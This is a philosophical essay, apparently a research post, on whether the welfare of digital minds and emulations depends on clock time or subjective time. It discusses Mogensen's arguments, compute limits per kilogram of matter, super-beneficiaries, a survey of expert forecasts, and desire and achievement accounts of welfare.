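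Mogensen acknowledges in a footnote that someone who believes in such gaps might reject step 1. But the gaps make no difference if the slow run uses slower components, because then the signals themselves take longer.

### Are the lives the same from the inside?

Simone cannot find out which run she is in. Someone could tell her, but then her run would differ from the others. One could therefore argue that the lives are the same from the inside, and that experiences that are the same from the inside have the same value.

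Vacchablogga gives a plain version of this argument. If what it's like to have one experience is *exactly* the same as what it's like to have another, the two have the same intrinsic value. The blog post applies this to a pain that lasts 5 minutes and a pain that lasts 10 minutes while time subjectively passes twice as fast. It argues that these are exactly alike for the person who has them, because that is what "time subjectively passes twice as fast" means, and so they are equally bad.

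The argument is valid, but a supporter of clock time can reject its main principle. How a pain feels might determine how bad it is at each moment but not how much of it there is. A second glass of the same wine tastes like the first, but two glasses are more wine than one. The two sides disagree about whether clock time measures the amount of pain, so the principle won't persuade anyone who thinks it does.

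Mogensen tries to state more carefully what it means for two experiences to be the same from the inside. They have to seem the same all the way through, not just at the end. Six minutes of pain might end the same way as one minute of pain with false memories of five earlier minutes, but the six minutes are clearly worse, and you could easily have told the two apart during the first five.

He therefore proposes that two experiences are *subjectively indistinguishable* if the subject of either one could not know at any point, from how things feel at that point, that her experience differs from the other at the matching point.

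But which points match? For Simone's two lives, the answer depends on how we pair up their moments:

| Rule for pairing moments | What matches the point 21 minutes into the fast run | Could Simone tell the two moments apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Same clock time since the start | 21 minutes into the slow run, when she is a newborn baby | Yes, since she is 40 in the fast run |
| Same felt time since the start | 40 years into the slow run, when she is also 40 | No |

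If we pair moments by clock time, the lives are easy to tell apart, and nothing in the fast run matches the slow run after its first 42 minutes. But this rule seems to assume that clock time matters. If we pair moments by felt time, the lives are indistinguishable, but Mogensen thinks this rule assumes that felt time matters. So neither rule can support a view about duration without already assuming that view.

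A supporter of the replay argument might say that we don't need to measure time, since we can match Simone's 40th birthday in one run with her 40th birthday in the other. We could naturally generalise this by counting two experiences as indistinguishable if there is *some* one-to-one pairing of their moments under which the subject can't tell the paired moments apart. Simone's lives pass this test, which doesn't use either kind of duration.

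### A pain that lasts one second or two

Mogensen has a counterexample to this version. Imagine a very simple mind that comes into existence, feels a pain of constant intensity for one second and then ceases to exist. It has almost no memory, and at any moment is aware only of the pain of the last few milliseconds. Now imagine the same mind feeling the same constant pain for two seconds.

We can pair the moment t seconds into the short pain with the moment

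f(t) = 2t

seconds into the long one. The moment at 0.3 seconds goes with the one at 0.6, and the moment at 0.5 goes with the one at 1. Every moment of each pain has exactly one partner, and the order stays the same. The mind can't tell any paired moments apart, because every moment feels exactly like every other. (This is why it has to have almost no memory. With an ordinary memory, it could notice after a second and a half that the pain had lasted longer than a second.)

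So the two pains are indistinguishable by this test, but the two-second pain seems worse because it is just like the one-second pain at every point and lasts twice as long. If it is worse, indistinguishable experiences can differ in value, and the fact that Simone can't tell her lives apart doesn't show that they are equally good.

A commenter on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* compares Mogensen's definition of indistinguishable experiences to a mistake about numbers. The numbers from 0 to 1 can be paired one to one with the numbers from 0 to 2, but that doesn't make the two ranges mathematically indistinguishable. The commenter wonders whether the same mistake makes the definition seem plausible. Mogensen replies that his definition also requires that the subject be unable to tell the paired moments apart.

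This answers the parody as stated, but not the whole worry. A one-to-one pairing doesn't depend on length, and length is the only difference between the two pains. So the counterexample may show only that this is a poor definition of being the same from the inside. We could repair it by requiring paired stretches of experience to be equally long, but then we would again have to choose between clock time and felt time.

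### Lee's five and fifteen minutes

Lee uses the same kind of pairing to reach a more disturbing conclusion, that nothing in how they feel makes 15 minutes of constant pain worse than 5. He pairs each moment t minutes into the shorter pain with the moment 3t minutes into the longer one, so minute 2 goes with minute 6.

Unlike Mogensen, Lee is talking about ordinary people with ordinary memories, since he doesn't count the thought that a pain has gone on for ages as part of the pain. Lee also thinks the same pairing would work if the short experiences that make up a long one each lasted a millisecond instead of an instant, because they could overlap to form something like a continuous series.

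Simone's lives would also match on Lee's view, which could support step 2 of the replay argument, but the same standard has the hard-to-accept implication that 15 minutes of pain are no worse than 5. Mogensen treats it as obvious that the longer pain is worse, and so gives up the idea that matching experiences have equal value. Lee keeps his theory of experience and considers whether our preference for shorter pains might have no basis in the pains themselves.

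### Does the uniform pain count against felt time?

Supporters of felt time can also say that the uniform pain is worse when it lasts two seconds instead of one. So the case may not be evidence for the clock-time view, even though clock time is the obvious difference between the two pains.

In the 2023 working paper, Mogensen imagines a mind that can't remember anything from even a second ago, and whose pains sometimes last one minute and sometimes two. In one sense the two-minute pain doesn't feel any longer, because the mind can't tell the difference. If felt duration meant how long the whole pain seemed, the felt-time view would imply that the extra minute did no harm.

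We can instead treat felt duration as the sum of the felt durations of a pain's parts. Mogensen suggests that even people with good memories may have no single experience of a whole minute, since estimates of how much time we perceive at once are usually below a second. On this view, the two-minute pain contains more felt time than the one-minute pain, whether or not the mind notices.

A supporter of felt time can therefore agree with Mogensen about the uniform pain and still hold that Simone's lives are equally good, because the parts of each life add up to the same amount of felt time. But this reasoning assumes the felt-time view, so the supporter can't then use the lives' equality as evidence for that view, which was the purpose of the replay argument.

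### Does a computation care how long it takes?

The other argument for step 2 is about the computation, regardless of how the lives seem to Simone. It starts from the *Turing machine*, a simple mathematical model of a computer with a tape of symbols and a list of rules. At each step the machine reads one symbol, and the rules determine what it writes, which way it moves along the tape and which internal state it enters next. Each arrangement of tape, position and internal state leads to the next one.

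The model doesn't specify how long a step takes. A machine that takes one step per nanosecond and one that takes one step per century perform the same computation if they go through the same steps. So if a mind is nothing more than a computation of this kind, it seems that speed can't affect what the mind is like or how much welfare its experiences contain.

Mogensen thinks this reads too much into the model's omission of time. Critics of the computational theory of mind, such as van Gelder and Port, have long objected that Turing machines can't describe how thinking unfolds in real time. Defenders usually answer that we can add assumptions about how long the brain takes over each operation. On either view, the model on its own is an incomplete description of a real mind, so its omission of time doesn't show that how long a mind's operations take makes no difference.

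The objection applies not just to computers but to any theory that describes a mind as one state after another without saying how long the states last. We can't infer from such a theory that time makes no difference to welfare.

But timing matters to real thinking largely because of coordination, either between parts of the brain or with the outside world. To catch a ball, for instance, a person has to move a hand before it arrives. If Simone lives in a virtual world that speeds up with her, the ball speeds up too and she catches it on every run. The fact that real thinking unfolds in time shows that *relative* timing matters, and a uniform speed-up leaves relative timing unchanged. Someone who thinks absolute speed also matters needs a further reason.

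Mogensen mentions a controversial theory that might provide a reason, the mirroring principle, which Phillips has defended. It holds that an experience that represents something as having a property in time must have that property itself, so an experience of change has to change. If this applied to lengths in seconds, only a one-second experience could represent a one-second sound, and the fast run couldn't contain the same experiences as the slow one. Phillips's idea that we perceive durations only in comparison with other things would presumably avoid this, since the comparisons are the same at every speed. Mogensen doesn't rely on the principle, and says only that we should presume a timeless model of consciousness to be incomplete.

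### More steps, or the same steps held for longer?

Even if the Turing machine is an incomplete model, a digital mind might avoid the counterexample of the uniform pain, because it goes through separate states that we can count. A commenter on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* suggests adding up a digital mind's experience state by state instead of measuring it over continuous time. The commenter also thinks that, strictly speaking, an experience can't be sped up any more than the sequence of whole numbers can.

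To see what difference this makes, suppose that a digital mind computes its pain in steps of one millisecond. There are two ways to make a one-second pain last for two seconds:

| Run | Steps of pain | Time per step | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1 ms | 1 second |
| Twice as much pain at the same speed | 2,000 | 1 ms | 2 seconds |
| The original at half speed | 1,000 | 2 ms | 2 seconds |

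The rule f(t) = 2t pairs the instants of the original equally well with those of either two-second run. But if we pair steps instead, the original matches the half-speed run exactly, because each has 1,000 steps, while the longer pain at normal speed has 1,000 steps left over. A supporter of the replay argument can therefore say that experiences have equal value when their steps match one to one. This makes Simone's lives equal without making a long pain equal to a short one.

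It also casts doubt on how much we can learn about slowed minds from the case of the uniform pain. In Mogensen's example, the mind is aware of the same few milliseconds at a time in both cases, so presumably its speed doesn't change. The two-second pain then corresponds to the middle row of the table, while Simone's slow run is like the last row. Our intuition that two seconds are worse comes from brains running at their usual speed, where twice the clock time also means twice as much neural firing. Nobody has ever had a half-speed pain, which would take more clock time without containing more neural events.

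But counting steps has its own problems. Programs that simulate brains usually advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of biological time. If a programmer switched to steps of 0.05 milliseconds for greater accuracy, the same simulated second would take twice as many steps, but it would be very strange if it contained twice as much pain. We could avoid this by counting simulated seconds instead. For an emulation, though, simulated time is s × t, so this gives the same formula as the felt-time view, and we would still need to explain why this quantity matters. And an AI system that doesn't simulate a brain may have no simulated seconds to count.

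If a pain is completely uniform, so that nothing in the mind changes from one step to the next, the longer pain and the half-speed pain are the same unchanging state held for two seconds. They differ only in how often the processor recalculates that state, and recalculating the same values twice as often seems unlikely to make the pain twice as bad. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, which measures experience by how much happens in a mind, lists unchanging states that last for different lengths of time as a possible counterexample to its own view. One could reply that a completely unchanging state might not be a pain at all, since even a steady ache in a human involves neurons that keep firing.

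The commenter's own example shows that countable states don't by themselves make the lives equal. It uses a mind with only two states, which have welfare 0 and 1:

- The original experience is 0, 1, 0, 1, with a total welfare of 2.
- At half speed it becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, with a total welfare of 4.

The commenter concludes that the slow run contains twice as much welfare by assuming that time comes in tiny units and that the mind has a separate state in each. If the unit is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds, a one-millisecond step covers around 2 × 10^40 units, and a slower step covers more. Mogensen points out that these units needn't correspond to steps of a computation or to frames of experience. A slower clock would spread the same computation over more units, so the computation would still take up time even if time weren't continuous.

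The commenter then suggests that almost all of these tiny states might have close to zero welfare, and that slowing a mind down could add only more of those. If so, the slow run is worth the same as the original. The answer therefore depends on whether a mind keeps feeling pain while its computer holds a state, which countability doesn't determine.

There is some reason to think that running the same life more slowly doesn't make it worth more. A chip waiting for its next step is only storing the last result, which seems more like keeping a file on a disk than like thinking. But this applies only if the machine is slow because it waits. If it were slow because it was huge and had long wires, signals would be travelling throughout each step, and it would be much less natural to say that nothing was happening.

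### What each side has to accept

On the clock-time view, Simone's 42-minute life contains a millionth as much pleasure and pain as her 80-year life, unless the waits between steps are empty. Her owner could reduce her suffering by a factor of a million by moving her to faster hardware, even though she would have every one of the same bad days. Slowing her down would have the opposite effect. A day-long migraine simulated in 0.1-millisecond steps takes 864 million steps. If the computer performed one step per year, the migraine would go on for 864 million years, and someone who counted all of that time would have to call it about 300 billion times worse. (The same multiplication applies to pleasure, so it also affects whether very slow minds would be a good use of resources.)

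Many people find this harder to accept when they imagine the life as their own. *The Subject in Subjective Time* borrows an example from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. You take off a headset and discover that your whole life so far was an arcade game that ran your brain very fast for a few minutes. By the clock, you had the same amount of experience as if you had spent those minutes playing an ordinary game, or a game that gave you false memories of a whole life. The author thinks the life you really lived through matters far more than the other two, and also can't accept that half a second of agony that felt like a million years would be better than one second of ordinary agony.

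These examples don't depend on a definition of indistinguishability or on Turing machines, so Mogensen's two rebuttals don't apply to them. But the examples mostly restate the intuition behind step 2 more vividly. The thesis admits that someone who measures by the clock can agree about how good or bad each moment was and disagree only about how the moments add up.

The felt-time view also has an awkward consequence for slow minds. Suppose Simone's mind runs on slow components that are active the whole time, so that her migraine takes a century. A supporter of felt time has to say that this is no worse than a migraine that takes a day, although at any moment during those hundred years it would be true that she was in pain. The supporter can't defend this by saying that she couldn't tell the difference, unless they can explain why the same defence fails for the uniform pain.

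Mogensen thinks it possible that neither kind of duration matters in itself. If so, longer pains might be worse because they are made up of more events. On this view, two seconds of pain would be worse than one second at the same speed, and Simone's lives would be worth the same at every speed. But the view would need a unit for counting events that gives sensible answers for simulations with finer steps and for pains that never change.

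## How much welfare per second does each view allow?

For the same computer, the views about duration can give totals that differ by a factor of billions. Suppose n identical minds run at speed factor s, and let w be the welfare that one of them has per clock second at human speed. (If the minds are suffering, w is negative.) If speed doesn't change how intense their experiences are, the totals per clock second are:

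| View | Total | 1,000 minds with s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Felt-time view | n × s × w | 1,000,000w |
| Clock-time view | n × w | 1,000w |
| Faster frames fill gaps in experience | n × s × w, with s capped at 1 + y/x | 5,000w |

The last row uses the earlier example of 20-millisecond frames and 80-millisecond gaps, which has a cap of 5. If frames get shorter as they come more often, speed does not affect the total, which is n × w.

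To find the largest totals that physics allows, we need to know how many operations a mind takes.

### Operations per mind

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does. The method he trusts most starts by counting the signals that pass through synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and if neurons fire between 0.1 and 1 times per second on average, 10^13 to 10^15 signals pass through them each second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations per signal, including those needed for learning, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

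Working out when each neuron fires adds a similar amount. For the whole brain, the simplest model of a neuron takes about 10^13 operations per second, and a standard model of the electrical currents in each cell takes about 10^17. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough in total, and less than 10% likely that a computer would need more than 10^21.

The brain's energy use provides a rough check. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing a bit dissipates a minimum amount of energy, so a brain can erase at most about 10^22 bits per second. In notes published by Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan says this kind of calculation gives a very reasonable loose upper bound on how much the brain computes.

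These figures estimate the computing needed to match a person's abilities. A computer might do that in a completely different way from a brain, and then it could have different experiences or none. An emulation has to copy the brain's workings more closely, which probably takes more computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that simulating a human brain would take about 10^19 arithmetic operations per second, 10,000 times Carlsmith's middle figure. Fugaku, the supercomputer that simulated a mouse's cortex, can perform about 4 × 10^17, enough for 400 minds by Carlsmith's middle figure but only a twenty-fifth of what one emulation would need by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate.

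Lloyd counts operations on single bits, and an arithmetic operation on two long numbers takes many of these, so another conversion is needed. Carlsmith's example is the V100, a chip with about 20 billion transistors that ticks a billion times per second. Counting every transistor at every tick gives 2 × 10^19 events per second, but the chip performs only about 10^14 arithmetic operations per second, or one for every 200,000 events. The 200,000 figure overstates the number of bit flips an arithmetic operation needs, since many of the transistors do other jobs or don't switch at a given tick. The calculations below use 10,000 bit flips per arithmetic operation, as the earlier estimate for Lloyd's laptop did. With 200,000, every result in the next table would be 20 times smaller.

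### Ceilings for one kilogram

Dividing each of Lloyd's two figures for a kilogram of matter by the operations per mind gives the largest possible value of n × s. This is how many seconds of human-like experience the kilogram could produce per clock second if felt time rises in proportion to speed.

| Arithmetic operations per second for one mind | Single-bit operations | Lloyd's laptop (5.4 × 10^50) | Ordinary matter (10^40) |
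|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Carlsmith's low end) | 10^17 | 5 × 10^33 | 10^23 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's middle figure) | 10^19 | 5 × 10^31 | 10^21 |
| 10^17 (Carlsmith's high end) | 10^21 | 5 × 10^29 | 10^19 |
| 10^19 (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 10^23 | 5 × 10^27 | 10^17 |
| 10^21 (probably more than enough) | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^15 |

Even the smallest figure for ordinary matter, 10^15, is more than 100,000 times the combined experience per second of the eight billion people alive today. On the felt-time view, a kilogram of matter computing at its limit could therefore contain far more pleasure or pain per second than all of humanity.

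But these figures are upper limits, and some of the higher ones can't be reached even in theory. An emulation that needs a petabyte of memory, stored at one bit per atom, would fill a cube about a tenth of a millimetre wide, so signal delay would limit its speed factor to about 5 × 10^10. A kilogram of ordinary matter has room for about 1.2 billion such emulations, so n × s couldn't exceed 6 × 10^19. For Lloyd's laptop, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 2 × 10^28. Minds that need much less memory, or whose parts exchange signals less often, could get closer to the figures in the table.

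Heat is a much tighter limit. If each of the 10^40 operations per second in ordinary matter erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 100 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A fixed supply of power is a more realistic starting point. On Carlsmith's middle figure, a kilowatt could run about 33,000 minds at human speed if every operation erased one bit using the minimum possible energy. Reilly and Lloyd estimated that modern transistors use about 10^−16 joules per operation, and at that rate a kilowatt would run one mind.

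Lloyd also notes that getting data in and out of such a machine would be slow. At his example input rate of a trillion bits per second, filling the memory of a kilogram of matter that stores one bit per atom would take about 300,000 years.

### Dividing a fixed number of operations

Now suppose the number of operations per second is fixed and the owner can choose how to divide them. If the computer performs R operations per second and one mind at human speed needs k, then n × s = R/k, so running each mind faster means running fewer of them. The table uses a computer that could run 1,000 minds at human speed.

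| Minds | Speed factor | Felt-time view | Clock-time view | Gap view with a cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000w | 1w | 5w |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000w | 200w | 1,000w |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000w | 1,000w | 1,000w |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1,000w | 1,000,000w | 1,000w |

On the felt-time view, total welfare is the same however the felt time is divided among minds. One mind that lives through 80,000 years in 80 calendar years has as much welfare as 1,000 minds that live for 80 years each. This holds only if w stays the same, and a mind might get bored after the first few thousand years. Someone who cares about how welfare is distributed, as well as the total, could still prefer one of these arrangements. Fewer, faster minds need less memory, since the owner has to store one mind instead of 1,000.

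The gap view and the felt-time view allow the same welfare per second up to the cap. On the gap view, speeding a mind up beyond the cap wastes operations that could have run another mind.

On the clock-time view, by contrast, the owner can increase the total by slowing every mind down and adding more of them, so the limit is memory rather than operations. If a computer can store M bits and each mind takes m, the total can't exceed (M/m) × w.

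Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an emulation needs 1 to 3 petabytes, while Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needed 10 petabytes to store the synapse strengths in a brain simulation. At 1 to 10 petabytes per mind, a kilogram of ordinary matter could hold roughly 100 million to a billion minds. So on the clock-time view, it could contain at most about a sixth as much welfare per second as eight billion people with w each. On the felt-time view, the same minds could have 50 billion times more if they ran at their highest possible speed.

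Some techniques loosen the memory limit. Izhikevich didn't have 10,000 terabytes, so he regenerated the simulated brain's connections at every time step instead of storing them. That takes more operations, but operations are plentiful on the clock-time view. It wouldn't work for an emulation of a particular person, whose connections don't follow from a short rule. Many copies of the same person could, however, share whatever parts of their memory stay the same, much as one set of language model parameters already serves many users.

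### A mind that has almost stopped

The clock-time view has a strange consequence for very slow minds. Suppose an emulation is in agony, and its owner slows it to a billionth of human speed. In a calendar year, it now does only as much processing as it would in about 0.03 seconds at human speed, which is too little for a single throb of pain. On the felt-time view, almost no suffering takes place each year, but on the clock-time view, each year is as bad as a year of agony at human speed.

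The same applies to pleasure. With enough memory, the computing power that runs one happy mind at human speed could run a billion happy minds at a billionth of that speed. The clock-time view implies that this would produce a billion times as much welfare, although each slow mind would take about 32 years to think what the original thinks in a second.

The clock-time view also implies that total welfare jumps to zero when the emulation stops. The total stays at n × w however close s gets to zero, but once the owner saves the emulation to a disk and switches the computer off, it presumably feels nothing. This matters for anyone who suspects that a running program is in pain and needs time to investigate. If felt time is what counts, slowing the program almost to a stop is nearly as good as stopping it, but on the clock-time view slowing it does not help.

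A supporter of clock time could reply that a nearly halted mind feels pain only during short bursts of computing, and nothing during the long waits between them. A waiting chip seems more like a screen that is switched off than like Mogensen's LCD screen, which has to stay lit to show its picture. If digital minds did work like the lit screen, the emulation would go on feeling the same instant of agony throughout each wait.

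This is probably the best reply, though it works only for computers that are slow because they wait. It also removes much of the difference between the clock-time view and the felt-time view. If each step takes a burst of fixed length, a mind at half speed has half as many bursts per second and so half as much pain per second. The total is then n × s × w, as on the felt-time view, until the mind runs so fast that no waits remain.

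Another view is that slowing a pain down makes it less intense, perhaps because intensity depends on the amount of activity per second. If intensity fell in proportion to speed, the total would again be n × s × w. But a fast emulation's headache would then be 1,000 times more intense than the original, even though the emulation would describe it in the same words and could bear it just as well.

Someone could also hold that no mind is conscious below a certain speed. That rules out the most extreme cases, but it is hard to see what would determine the cutoff. Minds just above it would still produce the most clock-time welfare on given hardware. With a cutoff at a hundredth of human speed, the owner could run 100 times as many minds as at human speed, and total clock-time welfare would be 100 times higher.

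Finally, a supporter of the clock-time view can accept the result and say that a pain that really does fill a century is terrible. Perhaps it seems harmless only because we imagine a paused film instead of a mind in pain. This position is consistent, and the case is too far from ordinary life for our intuitions to be very reliable. The result is still a serious problem for the view, particularly for anyone who rejects the felt-time view because of its huge multipliers, since the clock-time view also has a huge multiplier, but for slow minds.

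### How speed enters the case for super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom define a *super-beneficiary* as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. They list speed as one of nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. They expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. A rich digital mind could therefore buy thousands of extra years of life by paying to run faster, which a rich human can't do. They think the extra life would be nearly proportional to the money spent at low speeds, but that each further increase in speed would cost more near the limits of technology.

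When the number of operations is fixed, speed appears to play a more limited role. If the operations a mind needs per second are proportional to its speed, running minds faster produces no more total welfare than running more of them. The total is large because each operation takes few resources. Speed affects how much of that welfare can go to a single individual.

Shulman and Bostrom note that speed is especially relevant to *person-affecting* views, on which we should benefit people who exist but have little or no reason to create new people just because they would be happy. On such a view, making 999 happy copies of an emulation might have no value, while running the original 1,000 times faster would give an existing person 1,000 times as much life.

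*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse individuals who outweigh humans with groups that do so. Super-beneficiaries are individuals by definition, but Shulman and Bostrom's first reason for expecting them is that digital minds can reproduce quickly, which increases their number without making any one of them better at gaining well-being. The objection doesn't apply to speed, because all of the extra felt time goes to one mind.

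If the clock-time view is right, the argument from speed fails, but most of Shulman and Bostrom's other arguments still hold. Digital minds could still need less energy than humans to stay alive. In one of their hypothetical examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life without any speed-up. Designers could also leave out boredom and other mechanisms that limit human pleasure, or create pleasures more intense than any human has felt.

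This section has so far counted only human-like minds, but Shulman and Bostrom also consider minds of other sizes. If welfare grows more slowly than the computing power minds need as they get larger, a given computer would produce the most welfare by running huge numbers of tiny minds, whereas if welfare grows faster, a few giant minds would be best. They think it would be a bit of a coincidence if human size were ideal. The maximum for a kilogram could therefore be higher than any figure in the tables, even if every other assumption behind them is correct.

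### What experts forecast

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including professional forecasters and researchers on digital minds, AI and philosophy. Participants estimated how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the *welfare capacity* of a given number of humans, assuming that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040 using machine learning. Welfare capacity here means how much a being can be benefited or harmed, so the forecasts don't cover whether the minds would be happy.

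| Collective welfare capacity equal to | Median estimate | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or longer.

Most participants don't seem to have based these numbers on individual minds with enormous welfare. Caviola and Saad also asked what share of all digital welfare would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was 0%. Some participants mentioned faster experience as a way for one mind to have much more welfare. One possible constraint the survey lists is that welfare may depend on objective duration, in which case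 extra felt time wouldn't increase a mind's capacity for it. But this clock-time view wouldn't affect a forecast based on large numbers of minds at roughly human speed.

The survey also roughly estimates that a trillion minds, at 10^15 arithmetic operations per second each, would need 10^27 operations per second. This is only about a billionth of the ceiling for one kilogram of ordinary matter, but it would take ten trillion V100 chips. On this estimate, the fundamental limits will hardly matter over the next few decades compared with the supply of chips and electricity.

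Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. They also question how precise such forecasts can be. The medians are best read as evidence that people who have thought about the subject take very fast growth seriously, not as reliable dates.

### Desires

So far w has stood for pleasure and pain. On *desire theories* of welfare, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and it is less clear how welfare in this sense scales with speed.

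In *Desire, time and ethical weight* (2006), Bostrom argues that a desire has more ethical weight the longer it lasts, and that we should measure its duration in subjective time. He starts from the problem that we want more than we can have, so we need a way to weigh desires against each other. He points out that an egoist who cares only about the present moment can do this by introspection, but everyone else has to compare desires that people hold at different times and for different lengths of time.

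Mogensen cites two other philosophers who think the duration of a desire matters. Dale Dorsey holds that longer-held desires are more significant because they affect a person's welfare at more times in their life. Chris Heathwood thinks it matters how long someone both wants something and has it. Neither remark settles which kind of duration is relevant. Dorsey's view leaves open the original question of whether a fast life contains "more times" than a slow one of the same calendar length.

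Two examples show how much the answer matters. An emulation in a virtual world solves crosswords all day. Each takes one subjective hour, and the emulation wants to finish the puzzle throughout that hour. At human speed, it satisfies 24 of these desires per day. At s = 1,000, it satisfies 24,000 per day, but each desire lasts only 3.6 seconds of clock time. The same emulation also wants a forest in the outside world to survive, and the forest survives for a whole calendar year.

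| How much a satisfied desire counts | Crosswords, per day, with s = 1,000 | The forest, over the year, with s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount however long it lasts | 1,000 times as much | No change |
| In proportion to clock time | No change | No change |
| In proportion to subjective time (Bostrom) | 1,000 times as much | 1,000 times as much |

On Bostrom's view, if a human and a kilo-em want the same forest to survive, equally strongly and for the same year, the kilo-em's desire would carry 1,000 times the weight, which is hard to accept. But his view avoids the trouble with nearly halted minds, because a mind that has 0.03 seconds of experience in a year has had its desires for only 0.03 seconds of subjective time. He also gives no weight to latent desires that exist only while someone is unconscious, so the desires of an emulation stored on a disk wouldn't count.

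For some desires, a rate of welfare per second may not make sense. Suppose the emulation wants the forest to be there in 200 years, long after its owner has shut it down. Ben Bradley and Dorsey disagree about whether someone benefits from getting a wish like this while they have it or when it comes true. If it is when the wish comes true, the emulation is no longer running and has no speed factor to multiply by. *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* (2013), a blog post about this debate, favors the time of the desire but questions whether benefits need to happen at any particular time. If they don't, we can add up the welfare in a whole life but can't say how much it contains per second.

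Measuring the strength of desires is a separate problem. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, the standard mathematical theory of preferences defines the strength of a desire only relative to the same agent's other desires. Multiplying all of an agent's values by 1,000 changes none of its choices, so w has no agreed unit for comparing different minds. Two runs of the same emulation are easier to compare, because we can at least stipulate that the same desire has the same strength in both.

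### Achievements

Achievements scale with speed more simply, because their value doesn't obviously depend on how long they take. Shulman and Bostrom mention an account by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas on which the best achievements are challenging goals reached through elaborate, multilevel plans. A proof that takes a human mathematician 2.7 years would take a kilo-em a day, and the plan behind it would be just as elaborate. If the two proofs are worth the same, the kilo-em can gain 1,000 times as much of this good per year. Someone who accepts the clock-time view of pleasure and pain could therefore still think that faster minds gain more welfare per year.

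Friendship may work similarly. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that it depends partly on a shared history, and two kilo-ems could build up ten years of shared history in less than four days.

But many achievements require waiting for the outside world. Suppose a research project takes a human-speed emulation nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for experiments. With s = 1,000, the thinking takes less than seven hours, but the experiments still take three months. If the emulation works on one project at a time, it can finish about four projects per year instead of one. Raising s to a million would barely increase that number.
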